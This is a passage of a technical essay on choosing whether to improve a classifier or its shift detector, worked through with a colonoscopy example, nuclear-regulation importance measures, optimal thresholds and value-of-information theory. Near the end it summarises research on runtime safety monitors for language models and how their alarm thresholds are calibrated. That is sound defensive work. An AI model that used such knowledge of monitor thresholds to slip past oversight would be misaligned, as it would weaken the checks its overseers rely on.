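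The price list and the accuracies are enough to calculate them, given a starting point. Suppose that half of the images are shifted, that the shifted images are like those in ETIS-Larib, and that the detector's balanced accuracy of 0.75 comes from t = s = 0.75. Then p = 0.5, a_in = 0.87 and a_out = 0.33. The four expected costs are

- A(a_out) = $4,722 for accepting a shifted image,
- F(a_out) = $1,921.50 for flagging one,
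- A(a_in) = $1,428 for accepting a familiar image,
- F(a_in) = $1,948.50 for flagging one.

The slope in t is −0.5 × (4,722 − 1,921.50), or about −1,400, so an extra percentage point of detection rate saves about $14.0 per patient. The slope in a_in is −0.5 × [0.75 × 6,100 + 0.25 × (−50)], or about −2,281, so an extra percentage point of a_in saves about $22.8 per patient. The other slopes are calculated in the same way.

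| What rises by one percentage point | Saving per patient |
|---|---|
| Detection rate, t | $14.0 |
| Pass rate, s | $2.6 |
| Both t and s | $16.6 |
| Accuracy on shifted images, a_out | $7.4 |
| Accuracy on familiar images, a_in | $22.8 |
| Both a_out and a_in | $30.2 |

The published conclusion holds if "classifier accuracy" means accuracy on shifted images, because raising both detector rates by one point reduces system risk more than twice as much as raising a_out by one point. If it means accuracy on familiar images, or on all images, improving the classifier reduces risk more than improving the detector.

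At this starting point R is about $2,090, which is $165 more than having a clinician examine everything, so the system isn't yet worth using. Its cost would fall to the clinician's if t and s each rose by ten points, or if a_in rose by a little over seven points, to 0.94. Accuracy on shifted images would have to rise by 22 points, from 0.33 to 0.55, to have the same effect.

### Why the ranking comes out this way

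When half of the images are shifted, the comparison has a simple form. The two detector slopes add up to

−0.5K(a* − a_out) − 0.5K(a_in − a*) = −0.5K(a_in − a_out),

and the break-even accuracy cancels. K is 6,150 here. The classifier's slopes involve the difference between a wrong and a right accepted answer, which is 6,100, and a small correction for the $50 credit. If we ignore the credit, both numbers are 6,100 and every saving is the same sum of money multiplied by a different factor:

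- a_in − a_out = 0.54 for a point on both detector rates;
- s = 0.75 for a point of accuracy on familiar images;
- 1 − t = 0.25 for a point of accuracy on shifted images.

The first factor is the gap between the classifier's accuracy on familiar images and its accuracy on shifted ones. A detector helps by separating images that the classifier handles well from images that it handles badly, so it adds little if the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds. The other two factors are the shares of familiar and shifted images that the system accepts.

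A point of accuracy on all images has the factor s + (1 − t), which is exactly 1 whenever t equals s. The gap between two accuracies cannot exceed 1. So at a shift rate of one half, with t equal to s, the classifier wins this version of the comparison for practically any accuracies. (The ranking does change with the shift rate, and above about 0.75 the detector would win even here.)

The kind of shift also matters because the gap depends on it. On images like those in CVC-Clinic, the gap is only 0.16, less than the 0.25 for accuracy on shifted images, and the detector ranks last.

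None of these factors contains a price. If a missed polyp cost $61,000 instead of $6,100, and clinicians still missed the same number, every saving would be about ten times as large and the order would stay the same. Charging for the clinician's time would not change the order either, because it would lower the value of t and raise the value of s by equal amounts. It therefore matters little to a ranking made at this shift rate that the prices are only illustrative. It matters more to the crossing points of 0.4 and 0.9, which depend on how often clinicians miss polyps and on what their time costs.

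### What the sweep may have varied

The description of the sweep omits the shift rate, the accuracies held fixed, and the kind of image on which classifier accuracy varied. The evidence about the kind of image is mixed. The notation denotes the probability that a prediction is correct, with no condition on the input, which suggests accuracy on all images.

The scale of the plot suggests instead that it varies accuracy only on shifted images. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, and the labels on the risk axis run from $1,600 to $2,300. At the starting point used above, raising the classifier's accuracy from 0 to 1 on shifted images alone would lower R from about $2,335 to $1,592, which fits the plot well. Raising it on all images would lower R from $4,320 to $1,295, which would not fit. Varying accuracy from 0 to 1 on all images could fit only if the detector sent about nine in ten images to the clinician.

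The published ranking may therefore be a comparison with accuracy on shifted images. If so, the calculation above agrees with it. This is inferred from the scale of an axis, and a different shift rate or detector could produce a similar scale. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues have released their code and data, so another team may be able to settle this by rerunning the sweep.

A developer who takes classifier accuracy to mean the score on the usual held-out test would choose the wrong component by following the advice to improve the detector. At this starting point, improving the detector is worth $16.6 per patient, while improving the classifier is worth $22.8.

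## Small improvements and large ones

The steepest slope identifies the best small improvement, which may not be the best large one. At the starting point used for the colonoscopy slopes, one more percentage point of accuracy saves $22.8 per patient on familiar images and $7.4 on shifted images. But the network is already right on 87 percent of familiar images, and gaining the remaining 13 points would save $297 per patient. Gaining the remaining 67 points on shifted images would save $498.

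R is linear in each accuracy, so curvature does not explain this. The accuracies differ in how far they can rise. Accuracy on shifted images would have to rise by about 40 points, from 0.33 to 0.73, to lower R as much as perfect accuracy on familiar images would.

### Three measures of importance

Reliability engineers face the same problem when they rank the parts of a machine. They have separate measures for how much the machine's reliability would rise if a part were slightly better, how much it would rise if the part were perfect, and how much it would fall if the part failed.

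The measure for a slightly better part dates from 1969 and bears the name of its inventor, Birnbaum. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, defines it as follows. Let h be the probability that the whole system works and q_i the probability that part i works. The Birnbaum importance of part i is

∂h/∂q_i,

with the reliabilities of all other parts held constant. The slopes of R are the same measure with expected cost in place of the probability of working.

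Birnbaum importance is also the probability that the part is critical, that is, that the system works if the part works and fails if it fails. Similarly, the size of the slope in a_in is roughly the probability that an image is both familiar and accepted, multiplied by the extra loss from a wrong answer. According to *Birnbaum Importance Measure*, a page from the software company PTC's manual, ranking parts by this measure helps to select what to improve when every improvement takes the same effort.

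The measures for perfect and failed parts come from a report to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, wanted to separate a feature's value in reducing risk further from its value in keeping risk where it is. Write R_1 for the risk if the part were perfect and R_0 for the risk if it had failed. Then

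risk reduction worth = R / R_1 and risk achievement worth = R_0 / R.

Both measures can also be written as differences, R − R_1 for risk reduction worth and R_0 − R for risk achievement worth, which are easier to compare with a budget. Vesely and colleagues recommend risk reduction worth for choosing what to improve, and risk achievement worth for choosing what to maintain and check. The two can differ greatly for the same component. Car brakes have a low risk reduction worth, because they seldom fail and perfecting them would prevent few accidents, but a high risk achievement worth, because a car without brakes would crash almost at once.

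If R is a straight line in an accuracy a, the three measures are linked. R equals aR_1 + (1 − a)R_0, where R_1 and R_0 are now the risks at a = 1 and a = 0, and therefore

- the slope is R_1 − R_0;
- the saving from perfection, R − R_1, is (1 − a)(R_0 − R_1);
- the loss from failure, R_0 − R, is a(R_0 − R_1).

The saving and the loss add up to the size of the slope, and both can be calculated from the slope and the current accuracy. The results for the colonoscopy system are as follows.

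| Accuracy | Current value | Saving from one point | Saving if it rose to 1 | Added cost if it fell to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, t | 0.75 | $14.0 | $350 | $1,050 |
| Pass rate, s | 0.75 | $2.6 | $65 | $195 |
| Accuracy on shifted images, a_out | 0.33 | $7.4 | $498 | $245 |
| Accuracy on familiar images, a_in | 0.87 | $22.8 | $297 | $1,985 |

System risk is most sensitive to accuracy on familiar images, mainly because losing accuracy there can raise risk so much. A team that retrains the network on shifted images should therefore check that accuracy on familiar ones doesn't fall, since each point lost raises risk about three times as much as a point gained on shifted images lowers it.

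### How nuclear regulation uses the measures

American nuclear plants have used importance measures for about two decades to decide which equipment deserves the most inspection, testing and paperwork. The older rules divide equipment into "safety-related" and the rest, according to a fixed list of accidents that a plant must withstand. Risk analyses later showed that some safety-related equipment matters little and some of the rest matters a lot.

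In 2004 NRC therefore adopted 10 CFR 50.69, a voluntary rule that splits each of the two groups again by safety significance, making four classes. The official online text, eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, still listed these classes in July 2026. Owners gain most from the class of safety-related equipment with low safety significance. According to NRC's 2006 guide to the rule, this equipment is exempt from the special requirements but must stay in the plant and remain able to do its job, though with a lower level of assurance.

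The rule sets no numerical cut-offs for importance. Those are in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), an industry document that NRC accepted for trial use in the same 2006 guide. The guideline uses risk achievement worth and Fussell-Vesely importance (FV), which is roughly the share of risk that would disappear if the part were perfect. *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs* (Laitonen and Niemelä, 2014) gives risk reduction worth as 1/(1 − FV).

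A part is a candidate for the safety-significant class if it exceeds any one of three values:

- a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.005, summed over all the ways the part can fail. A perfect part would then cut the frequency of core damage by more than about half a percent, which corresponds to a risk reduction worth of about 1.005.
- a risk achievement worth of 2, so that the part's failure would more than double the frequency.
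- a risk achievement worth of 20 for a common-cause failure, in which several similar parts fail together.

The guideline applies the same values to the frequency of large, early releases of radioactive material.

Its worked example is valve A, which can fail to open, fail to stay closed, or be shut for maintenance. None of these has a risk achievement worth above 1.7, so losing valve A alone would not double the risk. But valves A, B and C are all candidates, because the Fussell-Vesely values for valve A add up to 0.011, about twice the cut-off, and risk would rise 54-fold if all three valves failed to open together.

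Common-cause failures matter for the colonoscopy system too. If the detection rate fell to zero, R would rise by $1,050, and if accuracy on shifted images fell to zero, it would rise by $245. If one fault, such as a badly blurred camera, caused both at once, R would rise by about $2,057 rather than the $1,295 sum of the separate increases, because the detector would miss every shifted image while the network got them all wrong.

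The cut-offs do not suit the colonoscopy system. All four of its accuracies have a Fussell-Vesely importance between 0.03 and 0.24, far above 0.005, and none has a risk achievement worth above 2, so each cut-off puts all four in the same group. The cut-offs can sort a plant's many reliable parts into two groups, but this system has only two components, and one of them is wrong on two thirds of shifted images. A team working on it needs to know the actual savings.

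#### Checks on a low score

Under the Nuclear Energy Institute's procedure, a part with a low score goes through further checks before it is classed. Analysts recalculate the measures with the probabilities of human error and common-cause failure set first very high and then very low. For safety-related equipment, they also check that enough other equipment could do the same job. A panel of people who know the plant then reviews the result. The part is classed as having low significance only if the risk analysis, the check for backup equipment and the panel's review all support that. The panel can raise a part's class, but it can't lower it if the main risk analysis rated the part high.

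One reason for such caution is that a small share of total risk can hide a severe consequence. While reviewing a different set of proposed criteria, NRC staff found equipment that contributed less than one core-damage accident per million years, although the conditional probability of core damage was above 1 in 10,000. In some flooding analyses that probability was above 1 in 1,000, and the criteria would still have rated the equipment as low significance. A rarely needed component can therefore look unimportant in an average, and so may a detector if shifted inputs are rare.

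The procedure also doesn't measure how much a given effort reduces risk. NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* points out that nobody quantifies how the special requirements affect the frequency of core damage. Analysts can calculate how much a more reliable valve would lower risk, but not how much more reliable an extra inspection makes the valve. A development team has the same problem if it knows the slope of risk with respect to detection rate but not how many points a month of work will add to that rate.

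Analysts who can estimate the effect of a change can calculate the new risk directly and don't need an importance measure. The NRC may soon rely more on such calculations. In July 2026 it proposed an overhaul of its reactor rules, and one provision would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change to a plant causes no "more than minimal increase", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commission hopes to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

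### Perfect and missing components

The table above treats t and s separately, but both rates belong to the same detector. Raising both to 1 would reduce R by $415, from about $2,090 to $1,675, whereas perfect accuracy on familiar images would reduce it by $297. However, raising both rates by one point saves less than raising a_in by one point. Improving the detector saves more than the $297 only once t and s have each risen by about 18 points, to 0.93.

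Perfection is seldom on offer, so a team may prefer to replace 1 with the best value it thinks it can reach. Results reported earlier suggest some rough ceilings:

- Raising a_in to 0.94, the accuracy that the NICO++ network had on familiar photographs, would save $160.
- Raising t and s to 0.89, the balanced accuracy that one detection method reached on photographs of office objects, would save $232.
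- Raising a_out to 0.74, the network's accuracy on EndoCV2020, would save $305.

The order is the reverse of the order by slope. These ceilings only illustrate the method, because they come from other tasks and images, but they don't require any component to be perfect.

The cost of a failed detector depends on how it fails. If it lets every image through, the system works as if the detector were missing, and R rises by $985, to $3,075. If it flags every image, R falls by $155, to $1,935, because at this starting point a clinician is cheaper than the system. When a part can fail in several ways, the nuclear guideline uses the largest risk achievement worth among its failure modes, which here is $985.

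A classifier that always fails is much worse than no classifier. If the network were always wrong and the system still accepted its answers whenever the detector passed them, R would rise to $4,320. Without the network, a clinician would examine everything, at a cost of $1,925. The team can therefore estimate the loss from removing a component only after specifying what would happen in its place.

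The present detector saves $985 today, but with a perfect classifier it would add $660, raising the system's cost from $635 to $1,295. It would still flag half of all images, and each flag would send a correct answer to a clinician at an extra cost of $1,320.

Even an imperfect classifier can make the present detector not worth using. If a_in stays at 0.87, this happens once a_out passes about 0.76. At that accuracy the network is still slightly worse than the clinician on shifted images, but the small reduction in risk from catching them no longer outweighs the added risk from flagging a quarter of the familiar ones.

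Risk reduction worth can understate the value of a large improvement because it holds the rest of the system fixed. Perfect accuracy on shifted images saves $498 if the detector stays, but a sensible team would remove the detector, which raises the saving to $1,058. Holding the rest of the system fixed is harmless for a one-point gain, because nobody would redesign the system for so little. For a large gain, the team should calculate R for the system it would run afterwards.

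### Replacing a component's output with the right answer

Many machine-learning systems are chains of components with no known formula like the one for R. Engineers can still use ceiling analysis to measure how much a perfect component would improve the system. They run the system on test cases with known answers, then replace one component's output with the correct output and measure the whole system's performance again. The gain is the most that work on that component could achieve if the other components stay the same.

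Suppose a mail-sorting machine first finds the address on an envelope and then reads it, and sorts 90 percent of letters correctly. If people mark the position of every address by hand, so that the machine only has to read, it sorts 91 percent correctly. Perfecting the first step would therefore add one percentage point. Perfecting both steps would sort every letter correctly, so most of the possible gain depends on better reading.

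Unlike the formula, the method doesn't need the independence condition for a classifier and a detector, because the engineers combine the corrected verdicts with the classifier's actual errors. But they do need test images known to be shifted or unshifted, in about the proportions that will occur in use.

Engineers often correct the components one after another, leaving the earlier corrections in place, so the saving credited to each component depends on the order. In the colonoscopy system, correcting the detector first saves $415, and correcting the classifier afterwards saves another $380. In the opposite order, the classifier saves $795 and the detector saves nothing, because all flags are wasted once every answer is right, and at a shift rate of one half a perfect detector would flag as many images as the present one. The total is $795 either way. Correcting each component alone, starting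 from the real system each time, removes the dependence on order, but the separate savings then add up to $1,210, more than the $795 available.

A ceiling is also a poor guide if nobody can get near it. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, proposed simulating possible fixes instead. People carry out small tasks that imitate a repaired component, and the designers measure how much the whole system's output improves, so they can compare repairs before building any of them. The researchers demonstrated the method on an image-captioning system already in real-world use.

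Nushi and colleagues measure the whole system because an error in one component can spread through the others, grow, or disappear, which makes it hard to tell which component caused a bad result. In the colonoscopy system, the network misclassifies 67 percent of shifted images, but the detector sends most of these to a clinician. Only about 17 percent of shifted images are both misclassified and accepted, so a developer who looked only at the network would overestimate the benefit of improving it.

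## Thresholds, and what the detector is asked to find

Most detectors give each input a score for how unfamiliar it looks, and the system flags the input if the score is above a threshold the developers choose. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate t, because more shifted inputs exceed it, but also lowers the pass rate s, because more familiar inputs exceed it too. Engineers plot t against 1 − s for every possible threshold and call the result a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve for a useless detector is a diagonal line, because the detector flags both kinds of input equally often. A better detector's curve bends towards the top left corner, where t and s are both 1.

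Moving the threshold shifts the system along the curve and takes almost no effort, while development work moves the curve itself. A single figure for detector accuracy depends on both, and detectors with the same figure can lead to very different risks. In the colonoscopy system, a balanced accuracy of 0.75 could mean t = 0.98 and s = 0.52, or the reverse. At the starting point used earlier, R would be about $1,828 per patient in the first case and $2,352 in the second. Having a clinician examine everything costs $1,925 per patient, so only the first detector makes the system worth using.

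### The best threshold

Let B be the saving from flagging a shifted input instead of accepting it, and C the loss from flagging a familiar one. In the earlier notation, B = A(a_out) − F(a_out) and C = F(a_in) − A(a_in). The detector's mistakes then add

L = pB(1 − t) + (1 − p)C(1 − s)

to the risk that the system would have with a perfect detector.

Suppose the scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for familiar inputs and on d for shifted ones. The distance d measures how well the detector separates the two kinds. If the threshold is τ, then s = Φ(τ) and t = Φ(d − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Write φ for the corresponding density. Raising τ slightly adds misses at the rate pBφ(τ − d) and removes false alarms at the rate (1 − p)Cφ(τ). At the best threshold the two are equal:

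pB φ(τ − d) = (1 − p)C φ(τ).

The ratio φ(τ − d)/φ(τ) equals exp(τd − d²/2), so taking logarithms gives

τ* = d/2 + ln[(1 − p)C / (pB)] / d.

The term d/2 is the midpoint between the two centres and the threshold that maximizes balanced accuracy. The logarithm lowers the threshold when misses do more harm in total than false alarms would, and raises it when they do less.

For the colonoscopy system, t = s = 0.75 corresponds to d ≈ 1.35 with the threshold at the midpoint, 0.67. But pB is about $1,400 and (1 − p)C only about $260, so the best threshold is −0.57. There the detector flags 97 percent of shifted images and 72 percent of familiar ones. Its balanced accuracy drops to 0.63, yet R falls from about $2,090 to about $1,900. That is a saving of $190 per patient without improving either component, and it makes the system slightly cheaper than the clinician alone. (Real scores may not be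 normal, so the exact saving is uncertain.)

Changing the threshold also reverses the ranking of the components. At t = s = 0.75, one more point of classifier accuracy on all images saves $30.2, and one more point on both detector rates saves $16.6. At the best threshold, the classifier saving drops to about $9 because a clinician examines most of the images, while the detector saving stays at $16.6. A team that compares these savings before tuning the threshold can therefore choose the wrong component to improve.

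### The slope when the threshold moves

If d changes, so does the best threshold, and a slope for detector quality would seem to need a term for this. It doesn't. Let L*(d) be the loss at the best threshold. By the chain rule,

dL*/dd = ∂L/∂d + (∂L/∂τ)(dτ*/dd),

and ∂L/∂τ is zero at the best threshold, because that is what makes it the best. Economists call this result the envelope theorem. With the threshold held fixed, raising d changes only t, so

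dL*/dd = −pB φ(τ* − d).

This is the slope in t from earlier, −pB, multiplied by the rate at which t rises with d. The table gives the results for p = 0.1, B = 10 and C = 1.

| d | Best threshold | t | s | Loss L* | Slope in d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | flag everything | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −1.00 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.76 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
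| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 1.46 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.13 | −0.12 |

The theorem applies only to small changes. Raising d from 1 to 1.1 saves 0.032 with the old threshold and 0.033 with a retuned one. Raising d from 1 to 3 saves 0.27 with the old threshold and 0.46 with a retuned one, so a team that makes this larger improvement but forgets to retune the detector loses about 40 percent of the benefit.

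### Why a slightly useful detector is worth so little

R is linear in t and in s, but L* is not linear in d. Raising d from 0 to 0.1 lowers L* by 0.007, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.036. With a useless detector, the best policy is to flag everything, which has a loss of 0.90, compared with 1.00 for accepting everything. A score that carries very little information seldom justifies departing from that policy, so the system still flags nearly everything and its loss barely falls.

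This gets worse when misses are more serious. If B is 20 instead of 10, flagging everything is much better than accepting everything, so the detector has to be more informative before it can change the decision. Raising d from 0 to 0.5 reduces risk by 0.14 when B is 10, but by only 0.015 when B is 20.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this result in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it for a person who sees a signal and then chooses an action. An index measures how informative the signal is, with zero meaning that it carries no information. The original theorem has these conditions:

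- the number of possible states of the world and the number of possible signals are both finite;
- the probability of each signal in each state is a differentiable function of the index at zero;
- some best decision rule ignores the signal when the index is zero and changes continuously as the index rises from there.

The marginal value of information at zero is then zero, so if information is ever worth having, its marginal value must rise over some range. A detector's score can take infinitely many values, but Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to such signals under further technical conditions. The normal model fits this extension because, for any given score, the system still flags the input if d is small enough.

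They also infer from this that nobody buys a small quantity of information at a constant price. Suppose each unit of d costs 0.3 in the example above. Raising d from 0 to 0.1 costs 0.030 and saves 0.007, so it loses money, but raising d from 0 to 1 costs 0.30 and saves 0.32. A team that looked only at the slope at d = 0, where the detector is useless, would find a value of zero and never start a project that saves more than it costs.

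#### Exceptions

The theorem fails if two actions are equally good to begin with, since even weak evidence can then decide between them. In the example this happens when B is 9, where flagging everything and accepting everything both lose 0.9. The first 0.1 of d then saves 0.036, about five times as much as when B is 10.

It also fails if a rare signal reveals the state with certainty. Chade and Schlee give an example in which one signal occurs in only one of the two states. A rule that recognizes blank frames from a dead camera and never flags a good frame is such a detector. If the system would otherwise accept everything, the rule saves B on every blank frame it catches, starting with the first. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition for zero marginal value that depends only on how the signals change with the index,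 not on the decision maker's preferences.

Chade and Schlee show that replacing d with a relabelled scale of detector quality does not remove the problem. If the first unit of information has no value but costs something, the net benefit still falls before it rises on any such scale. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, changes more than the scale. He measures information by how far it is expected to move a person's beliefs, and lets the person choose the most useful signal of each size. The first bit of information then has a positive value, and returns never increase. If someone picks the least useful signal of each size instead, the marginal value at zero is almost always zero.

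A development team that works on a general improvement to a weak score is likely to waste its effort. The same effort may be worthwhile if the team can direct it at recognizing a few inputs with near certainty, provided that recognizing them changes what the system does.

### Chow's rule with shifted inputs

A detector that looks only for shifted inputs ignores the fact that the classifier is more likely to be wrong on some familiar inputs than on others. Chow's rule accounts for this by flagging an input if η, the classifier's probability of being right about that input, is below the break-even accuracy a*. Whether the input is shifted matters only through its effect on η.

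η is hard to know. Networks report a confidence with each answer, but that confidence can be too high, especially on inputs unlike the training data. *Rethinking and Recomputing the Value of Machine Learning Models*, by Sayin, Yang and colleagues, studies classifiers that hand low-confidence cases to a person. It finds that a complex model with unreliable confidences can be worth less than a simple, decades-old model whose confidences are easier to correct. It also argues that choosing between models by accuracy amounts to assuming that errors are no worse than the alternatives.

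Chow's rule can allow for shift explicitly. Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong about input x if x is familiar. Let g(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable x is among shifted inputs than among familiar ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is shifted are p g(x)/(1 − p). If the classifier is right with probability a_out on any shifted input, averaging over the two possibilities gives the rule: flag x when

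r(x) + [p(a* − a_out)/(1 − p)] g(x) > 1 − a*.

In the example from the first section, with p = 0.1, a* = 0.9 and a_out = 0.5, the bracket is about 0.044 and the limit is 0.1. An input with r = 0.08 and g = 0.5 has a total of 0.102, so the system should flag it even though it looks more familiar than shifted. An input with r = 0.02 and g = 2 has a total of 0.109, so the system should flag it too, even though the classifier would almost certainly be right if the input were familiar. The system needs both r and g to make both decisions correctly. If r is the same for every input, the rule reduces to a threshold on g, as in the normal model.

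Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that the best rule has this form for a somewhat different goal. They minimize a weighted sum of the error rate on accepted familiar inputs, with weight 1 − α, and the share of shifted inputs accepted, with weight α. The system must also accept at least a share s_min of familiar inputs. The best classifier is then simply the best one for familiar inputs, and the best detector thresholds the score

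r(x) + [α s_min/(1 − α)] g(x).

A detector that uses only one score is therefore not optimal for this goal in general. Franc and colleagues also show that an earlier method, which combines two scores with a nonlinear formula, is not optimal when both scores are ideal.

Franc and colleagues' other main result is that no method that learns only from familiar inputs and assumes nothing about the distributions is guaranteed to get close to the best rule, however many examples it has. The proof covers every family of rules that offers a real choice of detector. Intuitively, familiar examples contain no information about where the shifted inputs will lie. Their remedy is to add unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is in use, which are a mixture of familiar and shifted inputs. They estimate g by comparing this mixture with the familiar examples, and in their experiments the resulting rule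 did better than existing detectors. A team with a detector budget may therefore gain more from recording inputs in real use than from fitting another scoring method to the same training data.

### Detecting shift and detecting errors

A perfect detector of shifted inputs would lower R in the small example only to 5.5, because it would still let through the classifier's errors on familiar inputs. A detector that flagged exactly the 9.5 percent of inputs the classifier gets wrong would lower R to 0.95.

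Guérin and colleagues call the second task out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs it gets right, so it depends on the particular network, unlike an input's distance from the training data. They regard shift detection as a proxy for error detection, and they tested how good a proxy it is.

The researchers paired each of 27 sets of shifted images with two networks, giving 54 scenarios. The shifted images showed unknown categories, had been blurred, brightened or pixelated, or contained small alterations designed to fool the network. The researchers knew which images were shifted, so they could use those labels to simulate a perfect shift detector. Even for unknown categories, where every answer is wrong by definition, this detector missed more than 7 percent of the network's errors in most cases, because the network also made errors on ordinary images. For the other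 kinds of shift, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say exactly where shift begins. One network correctly classified 94 percent of ordinary test images, 80 percent of slightly brightened ones, 55 percent of brighter ones and 38 percent of the brightest. Any cut-off between familiar and shifted images is arbitrary here, but it is usually clear whether the network classified a given image correctly.

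The change of goal affects how developers should fit a detector. Developers often treat all the training data as examples of safe inputs, including the few that the network gets wrong. One network got 127 of 50,000 images wrong. Removing such images before fitting one type of detector raised the average share of errors it caught from 75 to 77 percent, with almost no change in the share of its flags that were correct.

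Later work has largely accepted the distinction between detecting errors and detecting shift. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set detector thresholds, counts a detector as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whether or not the inputs are shifted. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that land by camera, describes error detection as an important refinement of shift detection. It adds that many shift-detection methods can also detect errors, so the main change is in how engineers evaluate them.

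*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses nearly the same term for something else. It defines an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features that its final stage has been shown to rely on. These features can be missing even when the image looks normal and the network gives a confident answer. This definition is useful because a program can check it during flight, when nobody knows the right answer. But a network might have all the right features and still compute the wrong position, so the check is again a stand-in for detecting errors, though perhaps a closer one.

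Error detection is also limited as a separate goal. If a classifier has only two categories, a perfect error detector would make it a perfect classifier, because the system could reverse every flagged answer. Detecting all errors is then as hard as the original task. The R of 0.95 for a perfect error detector is therefore less attainable than the 5.5 for a perfect shift detector. Error detection is still the better test, since R depends on which errors the system accepts.

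### Measuring the detector by its effect

Even catching errors is not the final aim, because some errors do no harm and some flags do. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that compare the whole system with and without the detector:

- safety gain is the increase in expected safety when the detector is added;
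- residual hazard is the remaining shortfall in safety compared with a system whose model is always right;
- availability cost is the reduction in how well the system does its job.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a detector. If every error is equally harmful and every flag prevents the harm, safety gain is the share of inputs that are both wrong and flagged. In the small example, safety gain is 4.45 percent and residual hazard is 5.05 percent. Availability cost, the share of inputs that are right but flagged, is 12.55 percent. The example assigns a loss of 10 to each flag and 100 to each accepted error, so R = 10 × (0.0445 + 0.1255) + 100 × 0.0505 = 6.75, as before. The three measures keep safety and usefulness separate, whereas R uses the assigned losses to combine them into one number.

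The harm an error causes depends on what happens after it. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car with a pedestrian detector and a monitor that triggered emergency braking. Judged by the pedestrian detector's errors, the monitor seemed excellent, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But without the monitor, 15 percent of the 53 simulated runs would have ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented only half of these. It also reduced the time the car spent moving by 80 percent, because a single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

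The paper's other example is a drone that must choose a place to make an emergency landing. The monitor checks each candidate site, and if it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on its ability to reject unsafe sites, but 0.108 when scored on the safety of the place where the drone landed. The first score did not count rejections of safe sites, which can be dangerous when there is no other safe site.

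These are errors in the risk values. The drone's risk from flagging a right answer, r_right, is high because the fallback is dangerous, but a test that counts only missed errors sets it to zero. A team that ranked its options using such a test would overvalue t and undervalue s.

### Thresholds with guarantees

The formula for τ* requires the shift rate, the costs and the shape of both score distributions. Several recent methods avoid this requirement by limiting one kind of mistake and setting the threshold from examples.

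Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, use such a method to detect images altered to fool a network. They run the detector on n ordinary images, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the false-alarm rate they will accept. With 999 images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th lowest score. If a new ordinary image comes from the same source as the 999, its score has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the threshold, whatever the distribution of scores.

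Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply the same idea to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. As the model writes, a second program repeatedly estimates how likely the text is to be safe or correct, and the monitor raises an alarm as soon as the estimate falls below a threshold. The researchers choose the highest threshold that satisfies

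[n/(n + 1)] × (false-alarm rate on n examples) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the permitted rate. With 99 safe examples and ε = 0.05, this allows four false alarms among them. The limit then holds on average over possible sets of examples. A stricter version holds for all but a chosen small share of possible sets, at the price of a more cautious threshold that catches fewer failures.

In tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations, both versions kept false alarms within their limits, but the number of failures they caught depended on the score. On one model's mathematics answers, with a false-alarm limit of about 30 percent, the monitor caught over 90 percent of wrong answers when the score came from a separate checking program. It caught about half when the score came from the model's own word probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. Calibration sets the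 operating point on the ROC curve but cannot move the curve, so a team that needs both rates to be high still needs a better score.

A limit on false alarms restricts s but not t, and it doesn't account for the cost of a miss. In the colonoscopy system under the normal model, a 5 percent limit would put the threshold at 1.64, where the detector finds only 38 percent of shifted images. R would be about $2,550, which is $650 more than at the best threshold and $615 more than if the detector flagged every image. Schirmer and colleagues' method can limit missed detections instead, which would suit these prices better, but the team would then need labelled examples of the failures it wants to catch, drawn from the same distribution as those that will occur in use.

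## What a point of accuracy costs

The advice to work on whichever component has the steeper slope assumes that a point of accuracy costs the same in both. In the colonoscopy system, one more point on both detector rates saves $16.6 per patient, and one more point of classifier accuracy on all images saves $30.2. Detector work should come first only if a detector point costs less than about 0.55 times as much as a classifier point (16.6/30.2). If the classifier work would help only on shifted images, where a point saves $7.4, the detector should come first unless a detector point costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a classifier point.

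### The equal-return rule

Let S₁ and S₂ be the savings from one more point in each component, and m₁ and m₂ the costs of those points at the current level of accuracy. A dollar spent on the first component buys 1/m₁ points and so saves S₁/m₁. If this is more than S₂/m₂, the team can lower risk within the same budget by moving a dollar from the second component to the first. The best split is therefore where

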